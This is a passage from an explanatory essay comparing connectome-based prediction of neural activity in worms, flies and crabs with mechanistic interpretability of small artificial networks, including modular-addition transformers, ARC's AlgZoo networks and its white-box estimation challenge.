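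The finding concerned unstimulated worms, whose activity is a poor test of direct connections. The activity of two neurons that receive input from a third will rise and fall together even without a synapse between them, and a strong synapse between two neurons will not show up if both happen to be silent.

Uzel, Kato and Zimmer (2022), in *A set of hub neurons and non-local connectivity features*, found that the map was more useful when they looked beyond single connections. Most of the features that predicted which neurons were active together were non-local, such as whether two neurons receive inputs from similar sources. Hub neurons, which have many connections, were central to these patterns, and inhibiting several of them at once disrupted activity across the brain. According to Uzel's summary, *Connectomics in worms*, the number of synapses in each connection did not improve the predictions.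 "No correlation" is therefore true of the simplest comparison, between the number of synapses connecting two neurons and how closely their activities follow each other, but it is too strong for the connectome in general.

Randi and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from their own recordings of undisturbed worms. Raw synapse counts predicted the correlations between neurons poorly. The simulation, which follows signals along every path, predicted them somewhat better, and the measured responses predicted them best.

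The worm's wiring diagram differs from its signal atlas in overall organisation as well as in individual pairs of neurons. In *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network* (2024; published in PRX Life in 2025), Dvali, Seguin and colleagues compared the modules in the two networks. A module is a group of neurons with many connections inside the group and few to the outside. Across most of the head, the modules did not match. Most of the hubs were different too, though AVEL and AVER, a pair of neurons involved in crawling backwards, were hubs in both networks.

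The only module that appeared in both was the pharynx, the muscular tube the worm feeds with, which has a small and fairly separate set of neurons. The Simons Foundation (2022) had already reported that structure and function agree better in the pharynx, where there is less extrasynaptic signalling. This is some evidence that extrasynaptic signalling causes part of the mismatch elsewhere. But the pharynx is also simpler and more isolated than the rest of the nervous system, and either difference might explain the better match.

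In the worm, the groups of neurons identified from connections alone mostly aren't the groups that respond together. This is a reason for caution about splitting a network into groups by its connections and studying each one separately, even though that would be convenient.

### A model confined to the wiring

The same laboratory then produced a result that seems to point the other way. Creamer, Leifer and Pillow (2024), in *Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, built a model that may use only the connections in the map and fitted it to the recordings from the atlas. In outline, the model is

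x(t + 1) = A x(t) + B u(t) + noise

x(t) lists every neuron's activity at time t, and u(t) records which neuron the experimenter is stimulating. A is a table of weights with a zero wherever the connectome has no synapse. Fitting determines the other entries, including their signs. B sets how strongly the light drives each neuron.

A contains only direct connections, but the model can also predict how a neuron responds to one that isn't directly connected to it. Suppose neuron 1 excites neuron 2 with a weight of 0.5, and neuron 2 inhibits neuron 3 with a weight of −0.4. One unit of activity in neuron 1 produces 0.5 units in neuron 2 after one step and −0.2 units in neuron 3 after two. With a few hundred neurons and many overlapping routes, these indirect effects can look nothing like the wiring diagram.

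Creamer and his colleagues stimulated each neuron in the fitted model and compared the responses with those of real worms that they had kept out of the fitting. Worms differ, so even measurements from one group of worms predict another group's responses imperfectly. The model predicted the responses 92 per cent as well as such measurements would. If one group predicted another with a score of 0.50, for example, the model would score 0.46. The model could also infer the activity of neurons hidden from it, using the activity of the others.

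They then shuffled the map, keeping the same number of connections but putting them in the wrong places. Models confined to a shuffled map did much worse. Adding connections that the real map lacks did not improve the models. Mi, Xu and colleagues (2022) had earlier fitted a worm model to undisturbed activity in *Connectome-constrained latent variable models of whole-brain neural activity*. That model also predicted hidden neurons better when it used the connectome.

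Part of the apparent conflict with the atlas comes from different scoring methods. Randi and colleagues scored their models against perfect agreement, which no model could reach when the responses varied so much. The 92 per cent is a share of what was achievable, so if the worms' responses were hard to reproduce, the prediction is still rough. The earlier fit also rested on simplifying assumptions that the newer model may have avoided. I don't think the difference in scoring explains everything, but it makes "worse than guessing the average" and "92 per cent" much less contradictory than they sound.

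The model's success also depended on information that is not in the 1986 map. Creamer and his colleagues had to learn the weights and signs of the connections from recordings made while researchers stimulated neurons one by one in living worms. The connectome determined only which weights could differ from zero.

Because the model is linear, it treats the effect of stimulating two neurons together as the sum of stimulating each alone. The atlas cannot show whether this is true of the worm, since Randi and colleagues stimulated one neuron at a time and left simultaneous stimulation for future work. The recordings also came from immobilised worms, so the model does not explain how a worm steers or decides to turn. In September 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* still described the exact relationship between the worm's wiring, activity and behaviour as unresolved.

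The role of extrasynaptic signals is also unclear. If extra connections do not help, most signals presumably travel along the wires, which is how Andrew Leifer, who leads the laboratory, interprets the result. Creamer told The Transmitter that an unwired signal may still be very important for an individual connection, and that variation between animals could hide some of these signals. When a peptide carries a signal between two neurons that also have an indirect wired path, fitting could attribute the signal to the wires, and the model would then predict correctly for the wrong reason.

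Hannes Buelow, a neuroscientist who was not involved, thinks the model could be a significant advance because it offers evidence that the wiring causes the activity. But he added that the model doesn't show researchers where the causality comes from. He suggested testing it on a part of the worm whose pathways biologists understand fairly well, such as the sensory system.

### Can a shuffled map lose unfairly?

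The poor performance of the shuffled maps is the best evidence that the worm's particular wiring matters, so the reliability of such comparisons is important. Liu (2026), in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?*, studied them in models of three circuits in the fruit fly's brain. A modeller who has a connectome still has to choose settings such as how excitable each type of cell is, how strong a single synapse is, and how quickly synapses change. Modellers often adjust these settings until the model with the real wiring works. If they then shuffle the wiring without readjusting the settings, the shuffled model runs on settings chosen for a different network.

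Choosing settings by the real wiring's score would favour that wiring even if wiring made no difference. Suppose two wirings are equally good overall, and each scores above 0.8 in half of the possible settings, but not exactly the same half. A modeller who keeps only the settings in which the real wiring scores above 0.8 will see it succeed every time, while the other wiring fails in some of them. Liu proves that when the two wirings are equally good, this selection can never produce an average bias against the real one. Liu also ran placebo tests, labelling one shuffled fly circuit "real" and comparing it with other shuffles of the same kind. In all six families of shuffles, the labelled circuit came out ahead on average, though in one family the advantage could have been chance.

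Liu therefore ran each comparison in up to three ways. One kept the settings that suited the real wiring. Another tuned the settings separately for each wiring. The strictest also tuned them separately, but allowed only settings consistent with independent measurements of the fly.

In one circuit, whether the real wiring did better than a shuffled version depended on how the model's settings were chosen. The mushroom body is the part of the fly's brain that learns to associate odours with reward or punishment. Its Kenyon cells respond to odours and drive a much smaller set of output neurons, and dopamine released by a reward or punishment weakens the synapses between the two. Liu's model had 5,177 Kenyon cells and had to learn sixty odours in sequence, and it was scored on the accuracy of its memory at the end. Liu compared the real wiring with a version that shuffled which Kenyon cell had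 which outputs. The real wiring scored 0.09 higher both when the two versions shared settings and when each was tuned separately. When each was tuned separately within the measured limits, the real wiring scored 0.09 lower.

The result depended on what share of the Kenyon cells that respond to an odour belong to the α′β′ subtype, which has not been measured. This subtype makes up 17.7 per cent of all Kenyon cells and is reportedly the most excitable, so its share of the responding cells should be higher than that. But the real-wiring model learned best when the share was low. Tuning the model to learn well therefore pushed the share towards a value that real flies probably don't have.

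Imaging of real flies implies a share of about 44 per cent. At around that level, the model with the real wiring reached Liu's standard for learning in one of 120 settings, while models with two kinds of shuffled wiring did so in 34 and 28 per cent. Flies do learn odours with the real wiring, so Liu concludes that the model must be missing something. Because the model cannot do what the fly does, its results are weak evidence for or against any advantage of the real wiring.

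Other claims held up. In the same model, sending reward and punishment signals through separate dopamine neurons to separate targets, as the real wiring does, beat a mixed arrangement by 0.22, 0.40 and 0.22 in the three comparisons. The wiring also mattered in the fly's compass, a circuit that tracks the direction the fly is facing by maintaining a bump of activity at one place on a ring of neurons. The bump has to persist in the dark, when the fly can't see where it is. Across 400 settings, the real wiring kept the bump going in 42 per cent, and two forms of thorough rewiring kept it going in none.

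The third circuit shows the bias most clearly, because Liu knew the right answer beforehand. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues had used the fly's wiring to build a model of its visual system (*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, 2024). The version Liu tested has 45,669 neurons and has learned to estimate motion in videos. Liu reversed the spatial direction of every connection, which amounts to rotating the network by 180 degrees. The rotated network can do the task almost as well as the original if the part that reads out its answer is rotated too.

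With the original settings and readout, the turned network nevertheless had a typical error of 7.01, compared with 5.25 for the real one. A network whose connections Liu had scrambled in space, destroying the patterns that detect motion, did better, with an error of 5.74. Reporting that nothing in the video moved would have given 5.77. Liu repeated the test on fifty trained versions of the model, and the turned network did worse than the scrambled ones in all of them. Retraining for 2,000 steps did not correct the ranking, nor did retraining for 20,000.

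The worm result seems more robust than the mushroom-body claim. In Creamer's model, each weight belongs to a particular connection, so a shuffled map would need its own weights, as in Liu's separate tuning. Creamer's model also had to match activity measured in other worms, whereas Liu's mushroom-body model had to perform a task that might suit unrealistic settings. But the outcome still depends on what a shuffle preserves. Left-right partners are eight times as likely as other pairs to be functionally connected, so a shuffle that separated them could do badly for that reason alone. Finding out how much the rest of the wiring contributes would take a range of more careful shuffles, such as one that kept these partners together.

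### How many neurons someone has to record

Liu's mushroom body shows that a map can be accurate and still leave the activity undetermined. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, developed a theory of how many recordings it takes to make up the difference. They let one artificial recurrent network, the teacher, stand in for an animal. A second network, the student, had the teacher's wiring but not the settings of its individual neurons. A simple version of such a network gives each neuron the output

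rᵢ = f( gᵢ × Σⱼ Wᵢⱼ rⱼ + bᵢ )

where f is a fixed function, the r's on the right are the other neurons' outputs a moment earlier, and W is the table of connections, which the student knows. It does not know the gain gᵢ, which sets how sharply neuron i responds to its input, or the bias bᵢ, a constant that makes the neuron more or less active. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar adjusted the student's unknown settings until it reproduced the activity of a few of the teacher's neurons. Then they checked whether the student's other neurons matched the teacher's too.

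The wiring alone was often not enough to predict neural activity. In a talk on the theory in *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran explained that networks with identical connections could perform the same task with different activity. Recording a few neurons could remove this ambiguity. A student network given the wiring and these recordings predicted the activity of the unrecorded neurons well above chance, while one without the wiring did not. The theory can also identify which neurons would be most informative to record.

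This is less surprising given the number of unknowns. A network of 300 neurons has up to 90,000 connections but only 600 gains and biases, so knowing the connection weights W rules out most of the ways a model could fit the recorded activity with the wrong parameters.

The number of recordings needed depends on how many dimensions the activity has, rather than on the number of neurons itself. A few well-chosen recordings might help a great deal in the simulated network of 5,000 neurons mentioned earlier, whose activity has only six dimensions, while a smaller network with more varied activity could need more. Beiran and Litwin-Kumar tried the method on networks built from the connectomes of two fly circuits, the larval circuit that controls movement and the adult compass circuit.

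This fits the history of the worm reasonably well. Predictions based on the map and standard assumptions failed, and a model that combined the map with recordings did far better. The worm is a harder case than the one in the theory, though, because biologists also have to learn the strengths and signs of the connections, and some of the worm's signals bypass the connections.

### The same experiment on an artificial network

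A trained artificial network has no missing information of this kind. Its file contains the weights, their signs and any biases. The neurons influence each other only through the weights, and the timing of every signal is fixed.

A researcher could repeat the experiment of Randi and colleagues on ARC's network of 16 hidden neurons in less than a second. The network has 240 ordered pairs of different neurons, compared with more than 35,000 in the worm's head. She would need no statistical test to decide whether a response was real, because the same stimulation on the same input always gives the same result. She could also stimulate any combination of neurons at once. Biologists still need to do this in the worm to find out how far the effects add up.

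The worm's wiring diagram leaves out the signs and strengths of its connections, and the signals that travel outside them. These gaps explain much of why researchers long failed to work out the worm's activity from the diagram, and an artificial network has none of them. But the touch circuit was puzzling because only a few of its dozens of connections carried the behaviour, and knowing every strength exactly might not have made those few obvious. In an artificial network too, a large weight may hardly matter if the neuron behind it is seldom active, or if another path cancels its effect.

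## Small networks in which every weight is known

In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah listed several advantages that researchers studying artificial neural networks have over neuroscientists. They know every weight, can record or silence any neuron, and can study the same network as their colleagues. They can also edit single weights and construct inputs that make a chosen neuron highly active. They have far fewer different neurons to study, because many neurons share the same weights.

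Networks that recognise images often share weights, so that copies of one neuron respond to the same pattern in different parts of the picture. By Olah's count, the first visual area of the human brain has about 150 million neurons, while the early layers of the image network InceptionV1 have only about 1,000 different ones, few enough for a small team to look at them all.

Constructing inputs helps researchers distinguish what activates a neuron from what merely appears alongside it. A neuron that responds to photographs of dogs' heads might be responding only to the ears or the fur. To find out, researchers start from random noise and keep changing the picture in whatever way raises the neuron's activation. If a complete head appears, the neuron responds to heads, but if only an ear appears, it probably responds to ears.

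Editing is a stricter check than ablation. In one of Olah's examples, researchers rewrote a large part of a network by hand and put their version into the trained model. Olah thought that the weights and the rule each neuron follows are in principle enough for researchers to reason through a network, although he called doing so tricky. In practice, this has worked very well for one simple task and badly for another.

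### Adding on a clock face

Modular addition wraps round like the hours on a clock, so a meeting that starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours ends at 1. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned to add on a clock with 113 hours. The network had more than 200,000 weights, about 500 times as many as ARC's network for finding the second-largest of ten numbers.

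The method is easier to follow on a 12-hour clock. Each hour is 30° of the dial, so 5 becomes 150° and 9 becomes 270°. The angles add up to 420°, which is one full turn plus 60°. An angle of 60° is 2 o'clock, so 5 + 9 = 2 on the clock.

The network represents each angle A by two numbers, cos A and sin A. It can then add angles by arithmetic on those numbers:

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

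A similar formula gives the sine of the sum. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero, so the correct answer gets the highest score.

With one dial, the right answer scores only slightly higher than its neighbours. For 5 + 9, the answer 2 scores 1, but 1 and 3 each score 0.87. A second dial, on which each hour is 150°, widens the gap. On this dial, 5 is at 30° (750° less two full turns) and 9 is at 270°. Their sum is 300°, which is where 2 is. But 3 is at 90° and scores −0.87. When the scores from both dials are added, the right answer totals 2 and the best wrong answers total 1. With 113 hours, neighbours on a single slow dial would be only about 3° apart, and the network that Nanda's team studied used five dials that turn at different speeds.

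The team found the dials in the weights. They took the numbers that the network stores for each of its 113 possible inputs and split them into waves of different frequencies. The numbers consisted almost entirely of waves at a few frequencies, one for each dial. The cosine formula, with the five dials, also accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. In ablation tests, removing the dials' frequencies made the network perform worse, while removing everything else made it perform better. This is the kind of test Lindsay recommends, since the explanation implied that everything else was noise.

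Nanda's team had not fully explained how neurons that only add up inputs and cut off negative sums can multiply cosines. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues later showed in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) that in a closely related network, each neuron contributes a thin slice of the area under a curve, and the slices add up to roughly the required value. This let them prove limits on the layer's error with less computation than trying every input. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues had already explained why waves appear. They proved in *Feature emergence via margin maximization* (2023) that in a simpler type of network, any solution that separates right from wrong answers by the widest possible margin has to use waves.

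*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2024) proposes formal conditions that an explanation should meet. It explains a modular addition network as a short program whose last step adds up the cosines for each possible answer and picks the answer with the highest total. A well-known explanation of a circuit in a language model was too vague to test fully against these conditions, because it does not specify how several parts that do the same job combine their results.

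An explanation of one network may also be wrong for another, since other networks trained on modular addition work differently. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) offers a way to estimate whether two networks share an explanation without first explaining either one.

Researchers have automated some of this work for recurrent networks. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that turns a trained network into Python code. It converts the network's activations into whole numbers, which makes the network a machine with a limited number of states, and then searches for formulas that describe how the machine moves between them. The program produced working code for 32 of 62 simple tasks, including 13 that GPT-4 did not solve. Such code passes Lillicrap and Kording's test because a programmer can use it without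 training anything.

Both successes depended on favourable tasks. Addition on a 113-hour clock has only 12,769 possible questions, so a computer can check every answer, and waves suit arithmetic that wraps around. If the inputs can be any numbers, nobody can check every case, and the activations need not fall into a limited number of states.

### Finding the second-largest number

ARC released AlgZoo as a challenge to researchers who hope to understand networks completely. Its networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. The ones ARC has studied longest find the position of the second-largest number in a list, so for 3, 7, 5 the right answer is "third". They read the list one number at a time:

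h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = max(0, W_hh hₜ + W_hi xₜ)

scores = W_oh hₙ

Here n is the length of the list, xₜ is the number the network reads at step t, counting from zero, and hₜ lists the activations of the hidden neurons. The weights W_hi feed each new number to the hidden neurons, and the weights W_hh carry the hidden neurons' activations from one step to the next. After the last number, the weights W_oh turn the activations into a score for each position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. ARC draws the numbers at random from a bell curve centred on zero.

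The smallest network that ARC explains in detail has two hidden neurons and ten weights, and it reads two numbers. The second-largest of two numbers is just the smaller one. ARC's analysis led to a handmade version that is always right. If A and B are the two neurons' activations, it works like this:

Step 1: A = max(0, x₀) and B = max(0, −x₀)

Step 2: new A = max(0, x₁ − A + B) and new B = max(0, −x₁ + A − B)

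Scores: new A − new B for the first position, new B − new A for the second

After step 1, A − B always equals x₀, so step 2 compares the two numbers. If the numbers are 3 and 5, the neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first step, then 2 and 0 after the second. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the 3.

The trained network is a slightly distorted version of this and makes a mistake about once in 13,000 tries. Because each neuron either passes on its sum or gives zero, the possible inputs fall into six regions, and within each region the network only multiplies and adds. The second position's score exceeds the first's by

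a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive numbers that depend on the region. In four of the regions, knowing which of the two is larger is enough to prove that the network answers correctly. In the other two, a₀ and a₁ should be equal, and they are equal to within about one part in 2,048. The network can therefore go wrong only when its two inputs are almost the same, and ARC could deduce the error rate of 1 in 13,000 from the size of that gap. This took a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to be as precise.

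The explanation's surprise comes from the facts about the weights that ARC had to check:

| What ARC checked | Bits |
|---|---|
| The sign of each of the ten weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four W_hh weights is larger or smaller than 1, ignoring its sign | 4 |
| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in each of four regions | 4 |
| That a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal in the other two regions | 22 |
| Total | 40 |

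Each near-equality counts as 11 bits because 2,048 is 2¹¹. Almost no surprise remains once these facts are known. ARC thinks training probably had to select about 40 bits too, since the network would be less accurate without the near-equalities. ARC is therefore fairly comfortable saying it fully understands this network.

But ARC reached this result by going through the regions one at a time. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so for a network that reads a long list, such an explanation would need far more bits than the weights.

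The next network has four hidden neurons and 32 weights. It takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC found approximate symmetries in its weights, which let one calculation replace several. The resulting estimates are roughly as good as those from sampling with the same amount of computation. ARC believes it more or less fully understands this network, though it is less sure of this than it is for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a better, handmade network, which is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

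### The network with 432 weights

The network with 16 hidden neurons reads ten numbers and is right 95.3 per cent of the time. It has far too many regions to check, so ARC looked for groups of neurons that depend little on the others. Neurons 2 and 4 are one such group. After some rescaling, they change at each step approximately like this:

new neuron 2 = neuron 2 + neuron 4

new neuron 4 = max(0, x − neuron 2 − neuron 4)

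Together they keep track of the largest number so far, as they would for a list that begins 3, 7, 5:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 5 | 7 | 0 | 7 |

When the 7 arrives, neuron 2's value becomes 3, the old maximum, and neuron 4's becomes 4, the difference between 7 and 3. The 5 does not exceed the new maximum of 7, so neuron 4's value drops to zero.

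Three more neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the largest number so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the number just before the latest, and neuron 1 leaves out the one before that. This is useful because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number was the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the new maximum. For example, leaving out the 7 from 3, 7, 5 lowers the maximum to 5, while leaving out the 3 or the 5 keeps it at 7.

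ARC used this idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima, each leaving out a different position. It is right 99 per cent of the time, more often than the trained network. But it has 22 hidden neurons and the trained network has only 16, so the trained network must work in an at least partly different way.

Chalfie's account of the worm's touch reflex identifies the essential neurons but gives no formula for any of them, so ARC already knows a lot about these five by comparison. Still, ARC calls its explanation incomplete. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections and don't separate into neat groups, and ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade version. The formulas for the five neurons are also only approximate, and the errors matter more in the more complex neurons.

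None of this gives the 95.3 per cent figure. ARC would regard a mechanistic estimate that merely matched sampling as a major breakthrough for this network, and full understanding would be harder still. One good estimate could be luck, so ARC suggests testing the method on many versions of the network with noise added to the weights.

### Readers' attempts

Several people who read about AlgZoo tried to explain the 432-weight network. One of them found a fairly simple formula for the signals that four neurons (1, 6, 7 and 8) receive from the rest of the network. The formula uses the largest number so far, the second-largest so far and the time since the largest arrived. It accounts for about 99 per cent of the variation in those signals. But this reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce the pattern, and did not know how the network keeps track of the second-largest number's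 position.

Martin Keane found that silencing almost any neuron badly reduced the network's accuracy. A list of the necessary neurons would therefore include nearly all of them and do little to explain how the network works. He learned more by simplifying the input, setting every number to zero except the largest two.

In this setting, the network appears to store a position as an angle. Its activations follow a spiral as it processes the list, and the output weights convert the angle into scores for the positions. A second signal, about a quarter of the size, helps determine whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. This is another network that uses rotation, although its task is not circular.

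On lists with only two nonzero numbers, the network was always right. This made it easier to study, but it also removed the errors that ARC wants explained. The network gets 4.7 per cent of ordinary lists wrong, and these errors must come from the effect of the other eight numbers, so a good estimate of its accuracy has to include that effect. Keane also found many of his regularities by running the network, while a mechanistic estimate would have to deduce them from the weights. He described his early account as lengthy, with a fair amount of hand-waving.

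No complete solution seems to have appeared since, from people or AI systems. Jacob Hilton, an ARC researcher, still called the AlgZoo networks "uninterpreted" in *Miniature mathematical mysteries*, a talk dated 31 August 2026.

### Networks that nobody has trained

ARC itself plans to start with untrained networks. In 2026, its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reported estimates that beat sampling on multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP passes numbers once through a series of layers. ARC estimated the networks' average output on random inputs without running them.

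A single neuron shows how this is possible. Suppose its weights are 2 and −1, as in the earlier example, and its two inputs come independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The weighted sum also follows a bell curve, with a standard deviation of √(2² + 1²), or about 2.24. The neuron replaces negative sums with zero, so its average output is 2.24/√(2π), or about 0.89.

The neuron's output no longer follows a bell curve, so the next layer is harder. But each neuron there adds up many such outputs, and a sum of many random quantities usually comes close to a bell curve again. ARC's method carries the averages, the spreads and the most important departures from a bell curve from one layer to the next. It does better as the network gets wider.

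On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons each, ARC's best methods beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range in the amount of computation, sometimes matching its accuracy with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. They did even better on rare events. Sampling reveals little about events too rare to turn up in the sample, but ARC's method sometimes estimated the probability of events 100 times rarer than that to within 30 per cent.

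These networks have about 330,000 weights each, so the trouble with the 432-weight network cannot be its size. The departures from a bell curve that ARC's method ignores are small in a random network, but training can make some of them important. A method for trained networks would need a way to identify which ones to track. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction. It expects the next step, updating the estimate as training changes the weights, to be much harder.

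ARC's methods also get worse as networks get deeper, even when the networks are untrained. To find better methods, ARC and the contest company AIcrowd started a competition in May 2026 (*Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*). Entrants write a program that takes a random network's weights and estimates the average activations of its last layer. They can use any method, including sampling, and AIcrowd scores the programs on their squared error and the computation they use. The first networks had eight layers. AIcrowd later raised this to 32 and the total prizes to over $150,000 (*Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE*, 2026).

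At 32 layers, sampling did better than deduction, at least among the methods that entrants described publicly. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey, ruled out methods like ARC's as competitors. An update, jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, covers the later entries. The scores below come from the update and from skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*:

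| Method | Score in units of 10⁻⁷ (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| A new mechanistic method from a group called Team Puffi | 16.5 |
| Ordinary sampling | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard's sampling with evenly spread inputs | 1.6 |
| Team Puffi's evenly spread sampling with a mechanistic correction | 0.9 |

The two best entries in the table run the network on inputs spread evenly in all directions, rather than chosen at random as in ordinary sampling. Team Puffi then corrected the sampled result using a mechanistic calculation for the early layers, which reduced the error by about 18 per cent. Deduction was therefore still useful at this depth, but as an aid to sampling.

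Another entrant tested how well a mechanistic method would score if it knew the true average of every neuron in every layer and how the neurons vary together. It would have scored about 0.55, better than any score in the table. These quantities are therefore informative enough for a good score, and the difficulty is calculating them accurately through 32 layers with little compute.

The organisers removed two entries whose scores were too good for any published method to explain. They had not announced the official Phase 1 results by 18 August. The second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, and according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, it closed on 17 October. Official results for either phase do not appear to be public yet. The method that scores best may not be the one that most improves understanding, so ARC's *Algorithmic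 contribution prize guidelines* set aside separate prizes for the latter. ARC is less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling.

### Does deduction always beat sampling?

ARC had hoped to prove that a mechanistic estimate can always do slightly better than sampling, which is a stronger claim than its matching sampling principle. After N runs, sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N. The sum of these errors over all N is infinite, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this sum is finite.

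Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on 4 December that the conjecture is very likely false. An internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a closely related version, and the researchers verified it with the proof checker Lean. They had found estimators with the extra speed for several problems, such as estimating what fraction of true-or-false assignments satisfy a random logical formula, but the counterexample shows that this is not always possible.

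"Mechanistic" still has only an informal definition. If the stronger conjecture had held, "strictly better than sampling" might have been a precise substitute that AI systems could search for. Hilton and colleagues treat its failure as only a small reason to doubt the matching sampling principle, which the counterexample does not contradict. ARC's standard for understanding is therefore still an open conjecture, and its definition is still partly unsettled.

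### What complexity theory rules out

Ramaswamy's barrier applied to an experimenter who starts with only an animal's wiring. In *The computational complexity of circuit discovery for inner interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham considered an investigator who has the whole network. They studied MLPs and problems such as finding the smallest part of a network that can produce its behaviour alone, or the smallest set of neurons whose removal would destroy that behaviour.

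Many of these questions turned out to be intractable, meaning that no method can answer them for every network in a reasonable time as networks grow, unless some widely held assumptions in computer science are wrong. Accepting approximate answers does not help in general, and many of the questions stay hard even when certain features of the network or the circuit are small. So knowing every weight in a network does not guarantee that anyone can find the parts that matter.

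Like Ramaswamy's, these are worst-case results, so they do not show that the networks people train are hard to explain. The hard cases may be networks whose weights someone has chosen to encode a difficult puzzle. School timetabling is also intractable in the worst case, yet schools produce timetables every year. Training may or may not produce easier networks, though it did for modular addition. Adolfi and his colleagues also found that some less ambitious questions can be answered efficiently. For example, finding a working part that contains at least one indispensable neuron is much easier than finding the smallest working part.

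These results also don't explain why ARC's network is difficult to understand, because it has only 16 hidden neurons, few enough to try every subset. Keane's ablations suggest that the smallest subset that still does the task would include most of the neurons. Even after finding that subset, ARC would still have to explain why the network is right 95.3 per cent of the time.

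## Neuromodulation: one wiring diagram, several circuits

The 432 weights of ARC's network stay fixed after training. In a crab's STG, the strength of a synapse depends on the chemicals in the fluid around it, and a synapse that is strong in one mixture can have no effect in another. A wiring diagram that showed the sign and strength of every synapse would therefore describe the ganglion in only one chemical state.

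At an ordinary chemical synapse, the transmitter opens channels in the receiving neuron for a few milliseconds, and the current through them makes the neuron more or less likely to fire. A neuromodulator usually acts through receptors that start chemical reactions inside the cell. For seconds to hours, these reactions change how the cell's channels respond to voltage or how much transmitter the cell releases. The modulator therefore changes how the neuron responds to later inputs. Which kind of effect a molecule has depends more on the receptor than on the molecule, since acetylcholine can have either.

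### From a molecule to a rhythm

Proctolin, a peptide of five amino acids, is one of the best-studied modulators of the pyloric rhythm. Neurons outside the STG release it there, and it binds to receptors on most types of pyloric neuron, including the lateral pyloric neuron (LP), a motor neuron. Each animal has only one LP. When proctolin binds, channels open and positive ions flow into the neuron. According to *Proctolin activates an inward current whose voltage dependence is modified*, this current raises LP's voltage most when the neuron is already close to the threshold for firing. Proctolin therefore makes LP fire a long, rapid burst when it is near threshold but has little effect when it is far below. LP inhibits other neurons in the circuit, including the pacemakers, so a change in its bursts can also change when they fire.

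*Frequency-Dependent Action of Neuromodulation* reports that the size of proctolin's effect on LP also depends on the speed of the rhythm the circuit is already producing, because part of the current switches off over time.

Modulators act on synapses too. Several pairs of pyloric neurons share both an inhibitory chemical synapse and a gap junction. The inhibition is usually stronger, so the two neurons fire in turn. Some modulators shift the balance so that one neuron's net effect on the other becomes excitatory, even though the wiring diagram stays the same.

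One substance can also have opposite effects on neighbouring cells. Dopamine excites the main pacemaker neuron of the spiny lobster and inhibits the two neurons coupled to it by gap junctions. Its effects also depend on concentration. *Tonic 5nM DA Stabilizes Neuronal Output by Enabling Bidirectional Activity-Dependent Regulation* reports that micromolar dopamine immediately sped up the pyloric rhythm and made LP's bursts shorter, earlier and more intense. Nanomolar dopamine, about a thousandth as concentrated, produced none of these immediate changes.

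### Starting, stopping and reshaping the stomach rhythms

Physiologists can remove the STG from a crab, along with the nerves and ganglia attached to it, and keep it working in a dish. Most of its natural modulators arrive through a single nerve. After blocking that nerve, physiologists can add one substance at a time to the fluid and record what the ganglion does.

*Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* analysed a decade of such recordings from several laboratories. It sorted the firing of LP and of the pyloric dilator neurons, which belong to the pacemaker group, into a regular rhythm and 11 kinds of irregular or missing activity. In 141 ganglia, blocking the nerve roughly halved the neurons' firing rates and doubled the length of each cycle, and many ganglia began to switch between regular and irregular activity. Adding a modulator changed how often the rhythm was regular:

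| Substance added after blocking the nerve | Share of the recordings with a regular rhythm | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | – |
| Proctolin | 69% | 59 |
| Red pigment-concentrating hormone | 73% | 33 |
| Oxotremorine, a drug that mimics acetylcholine | 78% | 21 |
| Serotonin | 27% | 23 |

Red pigment-concentrating hormone can start the pyloric rhythm in a crab ganglion that has fallen silent, as *Red Pigment Concentrating Hormone is A Modulator* recounts. The recordings in the table were completely silent 7 per cent of the time without modulators, and never completely silent when the experimenters added this hormone. Serotonin made irregular activity more common, though its effect varies between animals and can speed up the rhythm or slow it down.

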